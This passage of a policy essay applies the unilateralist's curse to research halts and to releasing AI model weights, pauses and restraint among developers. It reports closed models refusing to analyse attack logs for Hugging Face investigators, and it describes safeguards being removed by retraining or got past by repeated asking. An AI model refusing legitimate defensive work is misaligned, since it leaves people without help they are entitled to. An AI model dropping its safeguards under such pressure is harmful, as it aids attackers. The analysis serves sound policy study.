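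Defenders of Asilomar can reply that a small meeting was quick and that the halt harmed nobody outside the laboratory. This is a reasonable defence of the letter that called for the halt, because a few scientists who stop their own experiments are only declining to impose a risk on the public and do not need its permission. But lifting a halt exposes other people to whatever danger remains, so outsiders have a stronger claim to take part in that decision.

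Supporters of the 2025 order made a similar point. Reason reported that Jay Bhattacharya, the head of NIH, said at the signing that the order meant the public could refuse to take the risk. But the public's role in the resulting system is small. The new review body must publish an annual report and the names of its members, while universities are only encouraged to include local people on their own review committees. NIH consulted more widely on its separate plan to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines, with six regional listening sessions and an online comment portal. In *A new social compact to grapple with “mirror life”*, Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) call for a broader agreement between science and society. There is time to arrange one, since the dangerous step is probably still years away.

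### What waiting costs

James Watson, who shared credit for discovering the structure of DNA, attended the 1974 meeting that proposed the halt. He later called the halt "a silly emotional response" and said scientists should be ashamed of it, according to the magazine Distillations. It had drawn in legislators who wanted to control the research and activists who wanted to ban it. By 1977 Berg was spending so much time on the controversy that he had little left for science.

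Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than many had feared, and NIH gradually relaxed its rules. Nobody knew this in 1974, so it does not make the halt a mistake. The delay was short, and the technology later produced insulin and many other drugs. Watson's complaint is stronger when it concerns the years of political argument afterwards, though some of that might have happened anyway once the public learned what the scientists were doing.

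The same objection has more force against the current American rules. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes a warning from the American Society for Microbiology that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. The government responds that the policy still allows scientists to develop essential vaccines and treatments. Urgent projects can also get a review within 30 days. How much these provisions help will depend on how broadly reviewers interpret the policy's definition, since scientists may avoid useful work that merely resembles what the policy forbids.

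Whether a halt is worthwhile depends largely on what people learn from it. Suppose a line of research has a 90% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 10% chance of doing harm worth 50. Starting at once gives an expected gain of 4. A year's halt would reduce the benefit by a tenth. If people learn during the halt whether the research is harmful, the expected gain rises to 8.1, because they can cancel it if it is. If they learn nothing and then go ahead, the expected gain falls to 3.1. The halt is therefore worthwhile if it has more than an 18% chance of showing whether the research is harmful.

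A halt should therefore come with a funded plan to study the danger. Asilomar brought together people who could compare evidence and design precautions. The American suspension has mostly meant waiting for agencies to write rules, which may improve oversight but will not by itself show which experiments are dangerous. Delaying work on mirror bacteria sacrifices much less, because chemists can pursue most of the likely medical benefits with mirror molecules alone.

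## Releasing the weights of AI models

A company that publishes the *weights* of an AI model cannot take them back, whereas the biologists who halted their experiments in 1974 could restart them whenever they chose. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers, and anyone who has them can run the model on a powerful enough computer. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and customers use the model over the internet. A model has *open weights* if the developer lets anyone download them.

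### Why nobody can recall a model

The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake by monitoring for misuse, banning users, adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic took its two most advanced models offline on a government order, then restored them about three weeks later. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer permanently loses these options once the weights are public, because people can copy them, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

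Even very large models are easy to copy. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which fits on an external hard drive. Running the model takes expensive servers, but people can rent them.

Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that this takes little money or effort, and that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for another purpose. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, without retraining the model. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, warns that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards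 however well it resists manipulative prompts. Licences also offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes.

Publishing weights is slightly less final than releasing rabbits, because websites can delete their copies and cloud companies can stop offering the model, which would deter casual users. Models also go out of date, but a model that can attack a piece of software today will still be able to attack it in five years unless somebody has fixed the software.

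### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a version less than a tenth the size. It released larger versions in May and August, watching for misuse in between.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, a student in Munich named Connor Leahy, announced in June that he would publish his weights on 1 July. He then talked at length with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, and decided not to. He still did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but he expected somebody to eventually build a model that was, and he did not want to undermine the habit of caution that developers would need by then. His decision is very close to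 what Bostrom and colleagues mean by "comply in action, defy in thought".

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, chose instead to publish their own version of the full-sized model on 22 August. They estimated that it would cost about $50,000 to train. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI published its full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

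Several groups could have published a full-sized copy of GPT-2, and once one did, the others could no longer keep such a model from the public by holding back. Leahy's decision to withhold his copy delayed publication by less than two months, and possibly not at all, since tests showed that his copy was much weaker than the original. Gokaslan and Cohen were probably right that their release would do little harm. Letting the least worried group decide turned out well with GPT-2, but that group would also have decided if the model had been dangerous.

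OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, after delaying the release for more safety tests.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The model nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

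Between those dates, the British and American institutes tested how well the model could hack. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in software that Chrome uses to run web pages. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, being able to run any code it liked, while the most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average. In another test, models tried to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

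These results are fairly reassuring, but one of Kimi K3's ten attempts on the network succeeded completely, and the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to attack.

Neither institute had any authority over Moonshot, which published the weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Moonshot also had a practical reason to publish them, since other companies could then host the model. It had stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

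Z.ai, another Chinese developer, was a little more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August. It first gave the model to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), and published the weights soon afterwards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, an ability that Anthropic had first announced in its Claude Mythos Preview five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but others have also found the model capable of serious attacks.

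One such test involved the web browser Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes security fixes some time before users receive them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to work out how to attack people who did not have them yet, for about $1,000 in computing. Mozilla could reduce the danger by delivering fixes faster, but if criminals start doing the same thing, Z.ai cannot cut off their access to the model.

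### How far behind open models are

Open models have usually trailed the best closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates, for several major open models, how much earlier a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index of ability.

| Open model | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 days |
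| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 days |

These five releases show no steady trend. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and its lag had grown to 93 days.

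Other general estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about four months, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put it at four to eight months. The range was much wider in 2024, when the research group Epoch AI estimated 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

Open models may be further behind on hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind closed models on short tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, but it used different tests, so this does not necessarily mean the gap has widened again.

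These figures are uncertain. Developers may have had stronger closed models in private long before they released them, which would make the true gap larger. AISI also did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so they may be slightly less far behind than they look. Tests of hacking also don't measure how far behind open models are in biology, where a mistake could be much worse.

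The lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to find and fix weaknesses. After that, attackers may have a similar model that is cheaper and lacks the safeguards. At advertised rates, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How many developers could publish

The number of developers who could publish the weights of a powerful model depends on what counts as powerful. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) has a timeline of major open models from eight developers: Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and OpenAI. It also mentions Nvidia's open models. Amazon released an open model, Ergo, on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). Google and Anthropic could publish the weights of their leading closed models at any time, which brings the total to at least twelve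 developers.

A stricter count would include only developers within roughly half a year of the best models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon qualify. Z.ai is borderline, but its GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous-generation closed model, in a coding test that Amazon ran. So about six developers could publish the weights of a near-frontier model. They are from two countries, or three if Mistral in France soon catches up.

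In the basic model, if releasing an AI model's weights is worth −1, there is a 65% chance that at least one of six independent developers will release them, and an 87% chance with twelve. But developers read much of the same research and often use the same tests, so their errors are probably correlated. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the chances to 45% and 57%.

More developers also become able to publish a model of any given ability over time. If publication would be worth −2, the chance that at least one developer publishes is about 7% when three independent developers have such a model and 24% when twelve do. A capability that seems safe while only a few careful companies have it may be much less secure within a year.

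### The case for openness

In July 2026, shortly after Kimi K3 appeared, American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions. The version in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models, signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reported more than 270 a day later.

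The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models that are just as capable. A hospital or a small software company can then test its own systems without waiting for a developer to approve it as a trusted customer. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used such models to fend off an attack in 2026.

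Open weights also let more people look for problems. Outsiders can study a closed model only as far as its developer allows, and closed models can fail in ways that outsiders never notice. AISI, which takes the risks of open models seriously, says that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to the weights.

Closed models can also concentrate power. If only three or four companies control the best models, they can decide who uses them, at what price and for what purpose. Anyone who wants to steal or sabotage the technology also has only a few companies to target. A business built on a closed model has to accept whatever changes the developer makes, whereas nobody else can alter or withdraw its copy of an open one. Anthropic's ability to take models offline in June was a safeguard for the public, but it must have been alarming for customers who depended on them.

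Releasing weights lets organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt a model to their needs and pay only for computing. It also helps people who were not going to be offered a suitable closed model. Mozilla gives the examples of a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who use a small model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves offline.

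This argument is strong for most open models, since a model that diagnoses cassava disease is no use for attacking a bank, but it is weaker for the few that could do serious harm. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which is often secure because many people can find and fix its flaws. But most software users want those fixes, whereas someone using a model to plan an attack will not install an update that makes it refuse.

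### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety as an excuse to protect its closed models from competition. On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

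Amodei thinks that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to use them for crime or terrorism. He wants the government to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as intended. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on companies that train their models on the outputs of American models, including his company's.

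He disagrees with the letter mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it helps attackers more. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily bought materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He wants to settle such questions with tests rather than assumptions on either side.

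Anthropic benefits if open competitors face more obstacles, and Amodei acknowledges that a ban would have protected American AI companies. But the signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on. The arguments have to be judged on their merits, and Amodei's seems better on biology, because software companies can send out a fix in days, but nobody can update the human immune system that fast.

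Testing before release would give developers better and more widely shared evidence, which should make mistakes rarer. But it would not remove the curse unless a bad result could stop a release. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but Moonshot was free to ignore their findings. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work, with China taking part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since they threaten China as well.

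### Whether this is the unilateralist's curse

Publishing weights fits the basic model in some important ways. Several developers can do it, none needs the others' permission, and nobody can undo it. Developers also differ in how much danger they see. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek's open R1 model, updated that May, scored higher on general tests of ability. Both companies may have judged correctly, because general ability is not the same as knowledge of weapons, but DeepSeek did not need Anthropic's agreement to release its model.

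The model of the unilateralist's curse fits less well with the motives involved. Some developers give away models to increase demand for something else they sell. Amazon says that its customers asked for the control that open weights offer. Governments also have their own aims. France sees Mistral's open models as a way to depend less on foreign technology, and the July letter is as much about American leadership as about safety. A country that uses open models to catch up with its rivals may have judged the risks correctly and may just care more about catching up.

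Private gains make harmful releases more likely. Suppose that six independent developers each gain enough from publishing to release any model whose value to the world they estimate to be above −0.5. The chance that at least one publishes a model with a true value of −1 then rises from 65% to 89%. Better estimates would help somewhat, but a developer with this much to gain would still publish some models that it correctly believed to be harmful.

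The order of release also matters more than it does in the basic model of the curse. Once an AI model of a certain ability is public, another of the same ability adds little danger, because anyone who wants to misuse it has a substitute. It may add a lot of good if it is cheaper or has better safeguards. The main concern is therefore the first release at each new level of ability. A developer that expects its rivals to publish sooner than they will can easily convince itself that its own release is harmless, much as Joliot-Curie's group did in 1939.

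The more than 270 organisations that signed the letter were defending open weights in general, not the release of any particular model. The count of 270 in favour and one prominent company against is therefore not the kind of vote that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Most of the signatories also could not train a model near the frontier, and many sell products that depend on open ones. Google and OpenAI signed but keep the weights of their best models private. That behaviour is better evidence than their signatures of what they think about releasing a frontier model, although they also have commercial reasons for it.

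A meaningful vote would have to include people with no commercial interest in the outcome, and ask about a specific model after the voters had seen its test results. EleutherAI, a research group that Leahy helped found a year after deciding not to publish his copy of GPT-2, has published many models of its own and signed the letter. People who support open weights in general can still think a particular model should stay closed.

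### Releasing in stages

Several proposals try to avoid an all-or-nothing choice. Özcan and colleagues would decide how open a model should be based on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable for science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, as already happens with some collections of medical data. Others could experiment with it in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Amodei's proposal also has tiers, because it exempts weaker models from testing.

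Restricted downloads have a poor record. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody leaked them publicly. If 100 approved researchers each have an independent 0.5% chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does is 39%. These researchers are in a unilateralist situation of their own because any one of them can leak the weights, so approving many of them is only a little safer than publishing. A sandbox is much safer because the developer can still close it.

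Developers can also release the same model in stages over time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Waiting lets them find problems while they can still stop the release. OpenAI took almost nine months, whereas customers had only eleven days with Kimi K3 before the weights came out. Eleven days is enough for a few tests of hacking ability, but hardly enough to discover how criminals will use a model, let alone to repair the software it can attack.

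Better safeguards might eventually make it possible to publish stronger models. Researchers are trying to build protections that survive retraining, to lock a model's weights so that only authorised users can modify them, and to erase dangerous knowledge while leaving the rest intact. Özcan and colleagues describe all three approaches as early-stage. A developer that relied on one of them and later found a weakness could fix it only in future models.

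The hardest part of any tiered system is deciding which tier a model belongs in. If developers classify their own models, the most optimistic developers will put dangerous models in the open tier, and the tiers will make little difference. Özcan and colleagues want government institutes such as AISI to develop the thresholds and tests, and to agree on them internationally. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. The companies and governments with access would then hold the kind of concentrated power that the signatories of the July letter want to prevent.

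## Whether one AI developer's restraint changes the outcome

A developer that keeps its weights private cannot stop its rivals from publishing theirs. In the basic model, if one of five naive actors withdraws, the chance that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1 falls only from 57.8% to 49.9%. The difference is the chance that the actor who withdrew would have been the only one to go ahead.

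These figures often understate the effect of restraint, because a developer that withdraws in advance would usually have held back anyway. Restraint matters more when a developer has wrongly decided to make a harmful release and then changes its mind. With five developers, each of the other four has an 84.1% chance of holding back, so there is a 50.1% chance that nobody releases. That chance falls to 42% with six developers, roughly the number that could now publish a near-frontier model, and to 15% with twelve.

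These chances are lower when developers tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two of the five developers have a correlation of 0.5, a developer that wrongly favours a release probably has rivals that favour it too, so changing its mind prevents the release only about 26% of the time. If the harm would be serious, that is still a large effect for one company to have.

### Buying time

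Restraint can be useful even if a rival eventually publishes. Suppose a developer is ready to publish today, and each of its four rivals will publish at an unpredictable time, after two years on average. If the developer holds back, the first rival publishes after six months on average. With eleven rivals, the average delay is about two months. Six months is long enough to fix many software flaws but probably too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

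However, delaying one step may hardly delay the outcome. On 30 November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the weights and the model's *alignment*, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

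Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The median answer was two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland expected a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. If Anthropic kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

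These estimates come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed, so they are very uncertain. They also leave out much of what Anthropic said it wanted from the delay. Six weeks spent making weights harder to steal may be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later than they otherwise would have.

### Whether rivals follow

One developer's restraint has a much larger effect if it changes what the others do. Suppose one of five developers withdraws and the other four become more careful, each going ahead only if it estimates an initiative's value above 0.5 instead of above zero. The chance that someone undertakes an initiative worth −1 then falls from 57.8% to 24%. But if the other four see an opportunity and go ahead with anything they estimate above −0.5, the chance rises to 77%. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society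 struggles* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned of the second possibility in June, saying that slowing down alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept going.

Anthropic's strategy nevertheless relies on rivals following its example, which its chief executive calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. He writes that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in those practices.

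This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the head of the company whose strategy it supports. It also concerns practices that a rival can copy without falling behind. By contrast, a developer that delays by six weeks loses ground unless the others delay too, and the first to delay can't be sure that they will.

Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes it a bad trade-off, because Anthropic draws its rivals into competing on more powerful AI as well as on better safety practices, which are still far from adequate. Amodei says a company could also set an example from second place, though with less force.

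Berg's group of biologists had more success in 1974 by publicly asking others to stop until a planned conference. A developer that wants others to follow should probably also make a specific request and say when it will decide whether to continue.

### Whom a restriction delays

A developer that withholds a model's weights delays only the people who have no other way to get a similar capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a model to work out who those people are and whether delaying them does any good. The developer already has a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can do one of four things:

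- keep control, by running the model itself or limiting access to it
- give the model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later
- publish the weights immediately with default safeguards
- publish the weights immediately with minimal restrictions.

Capable adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, for example by stealing weights, buying access through intermediaries, or using a rival's model. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain open-source software, can also look for substitutes, but they often have less money and must obey the law. Opportunists cause harm mainly when it is easy, and they usually have no substitute.

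Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant average rate, written λ. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to a group, publishing it immediately adds

q × e^(−λt)

to the capability that the group can expect to have at time t. His illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for capable adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The table shows the position after one year if the model is equally useful to everyone.

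| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | What publishing adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39q |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50q |
| Opportunists | Very long | Close to zero | Nearly q |

Restricting a model gives capable adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. In this example, withholding the model therefore reduces defenders' capability more than that of the adversaries the developer is most worried about.

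The result depends on how useful the model is to each group. In Commey's baseline, this usefulness, q, is 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders, so publishing adds nearly equal amounts, 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If the model were more than about 1.28 times as useful for attack as for defence, publishing it would add more for adversaries.

#### Why this does not settle the question

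Commey stresses that restricting defenders more than adversaries does not by itself make publishing the better choice. Opportunists gain the most from publication because they had nothing before. If a unit of capability does the same amount of harm in the hands of either kind of attacker, it would have to do about 2.8 times as much good in the hands of defenders for publication to be the better choice after one year. This figure excludes any permanent harm from weights that nobody can recall.

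With Commey's baseline numbers, giving defenders the model first does best, followed closely by publishing with safeguards. Controlled access comes third and publishing with minimal restrictions last. But he chose the numbers as illustrations, and the order changes easily. Of 2,048 other combinations, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, giving defenders the model first in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. When he narrowed or widened the ranges of the numbers, the share of cases where controlled access was best varied from 7.7% to 32.3%.

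A head start helps only if defenders finish installing their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights are released. At the baseline rates, the chance of this is about 72% with a head start of 1.72 years, the best length in the model. It is about 7% with a head start of eleven days, which is how long Moonshot waited before publishing Kimi K3's weights. An announced delay is therefore weak evidence of a useful head start unless someone also measures how quickly defenders act.

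Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack on its systems in July 2026, its staff first tried closed models. According to Commey, those models refused to analyse the attackers' commands because their safeguards treated the material as dangerous. Staff then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines to help examine more than 17,000 recorded actions. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that nobody else controls, though a closed model with an emergency setting for verified investigators might have worked as well.

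Commey's model also assumes that the developer's decision doesn't affect how quickly adversaries and defenders find substitutes. Everyone would wait longer for a substitute if the developer's restraint persuaded rivals to hold back too, and less time if rivals rushed to fill the gap. Because the developer earns money from controlled access, or wins users by publishing, its own preference is a poor guide to which policy is best for everyone else.

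### The dispute over unilateral pauses

In late 2026, writers on AI safety argued about whether a developer should go further than withholding a model's weights and stop building stronger models, even if its rivals carry on. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* had earlier distinguished two versions of this step. A company that is ahead can "burn" its lead by using the extra time for safety work, or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself.

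#### Alexander's case against stopping alone

The dispute began with "Against SURA", a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA is his name for the idea that the only ethical course is to "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under that definition, companies that take the dangers of AI seriously should stop even if they expect others to keep racing, and their worried employees should quit, even those who work on safety. Countries that share the concern should restrict AI regardless of what other countries do.

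Alexander's first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures that turn out well, careful companies were in the lead. If those companies stop, the companies least worried about safety will take the lead.

Decker (2026) also argues, in *Three Points About AI Safety*, that careful companies need a lead so they can carry out monitoring and accept delays. If they paused now, he says, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause now would use up the lead too early. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

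Carlsmith gives an example about two countries that applies equally well to two companies. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the careful company builds superintelligent AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is certain to rush, the careful company reduces the danger by building it first, as Alexander says. But if pausing has more than a 20% chance of persuading the rival to pause too, pausing is safer, because the chance of extinction falls below 50%.

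With more rivals, the chance that all of them follow is lower. If four rivals each independently have a 70% chance of following, there is a 24% chance that all four do, which is just enough to justify stopping. If each has a 60% chance, the chance that all four follow is 13%, and the careful company would do better to keep going.

The example also assumes that only the first system matters. Carlsmith points out that a second developer may add a risk of its own. If both companies build, neither system can protect people from the other, and the 50% and 60% risks are independent, the total risk is 80%. The careful company would reduce it to 60% by stopping, even if its rival continued. Alexander's argument is therefore strong only if the careful company's AI would make the less careful company's AI less dangerous.

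Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that modest versions of SURA would damage those preparations, and thinks that people who quit while raising the alarm obviously do some good. Rotblat's resignation from Los Alamos suggests that one departure rarely stops a project, though several together might slow one. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* explores whether researchers would pledge to pause their work if certain conditions were met. Such a pledge would lower the risk of giving up a job for nothing.

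#### Irving's conditional pause

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving prefers, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale capabilities research too. It keeps its staff and moves them to alignment and products. If this does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

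This makes being wrong about rivals much less harmful. In Carlsmith's example, suppose that a failed pause uses up some of the careful company's lead and raises the risk from 50% to 52%. A pause is then worth trying if the chance that the rival follows is above about 5%, rather than 20%. A short pause could therefore be a sensible gamble even for someone who thinks it will probably fail.

Irving argues that it would not be easier for each company to promise to pause if the others do, because a company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit how its teams already work, and adjust the definition later so that others can join.

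Irving's version has a similar difficulty at the end, when the company has to decide whether its rivals have followed. One rival may have stopped large training runs but not small ones, and another may have announced a pause that nobody can check. The company will have strong commercial reasons to conclude that the pause has failed. A rival that knows the pause is temporary may also just wait for it to end. It would help to state beforehand what counts as following and to let outsiders judge it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, tried to make the response more automatic. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause, and the others would hear about it and pause related work too.

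Lifland similarly recommends that the United States as a whole pause first, try very hard to reach a deal with China, and resume only if that fails, and then as slowly as possible. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

#### Buterin's reply

Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks the fallback plan in *Contra Scott on SURA*. As he describes it, careful companies race to widen their lead, stop just before AI becomes superintelligent, work on safety, and release their system at the last moment before the others catch up. He thinks this is functionally the same as the nationalist plan to race because "we" are the good side. He would rather treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he learned partly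 from Alexander's earlier writing.

A rule that allows the most careful AI company to race has a problem close to the unilateralist's curse, because companies have to judge their own trustworthiness and can get it wrong. If five equally careful companies each independently have an even chance of thinking they are the most careful, there is a 97% chance that at least one does. In practice, the rule will allow any company that thinks it is the most careful to race.

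Alexander replied that he favours bargaining and has always put a mutual pause first, but that the better side should not surrender when bargaining fails (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). He hates war, for example, but would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting while Russia continued. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but does not think any country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs.

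Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens builds its own army to do it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens' army or arrest it too.

Both sets of comparisons assume an answer to the question in dispute. Ukraine's army protects Ukrainians, so laying down arms would leave them worse off, whereas the second army in Mexico is itself a threat to the government. Whether a careful AI company is more like Ukraine's army or Mexico's second army depends on how likely it is to keep control of what it builds and whether its AI could protect people from AI built by others.

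Buterin's principle, "pause if the others pause", also doesn't settle the matter on its own. If everyone followed it, they might all pause or all keep racing, each waiting for the rest. Carlsmith compares this to a *stag hunt*, a game in which each hunter does best by cooperating if the others do too. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. But someone has to go first, and Irving's temporary pause is a way to do so while giving up fairly little. Alexander's second choice, a pause among the most safety-minded companies, is fairly close to this.

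### Safety policies that depend on rivals

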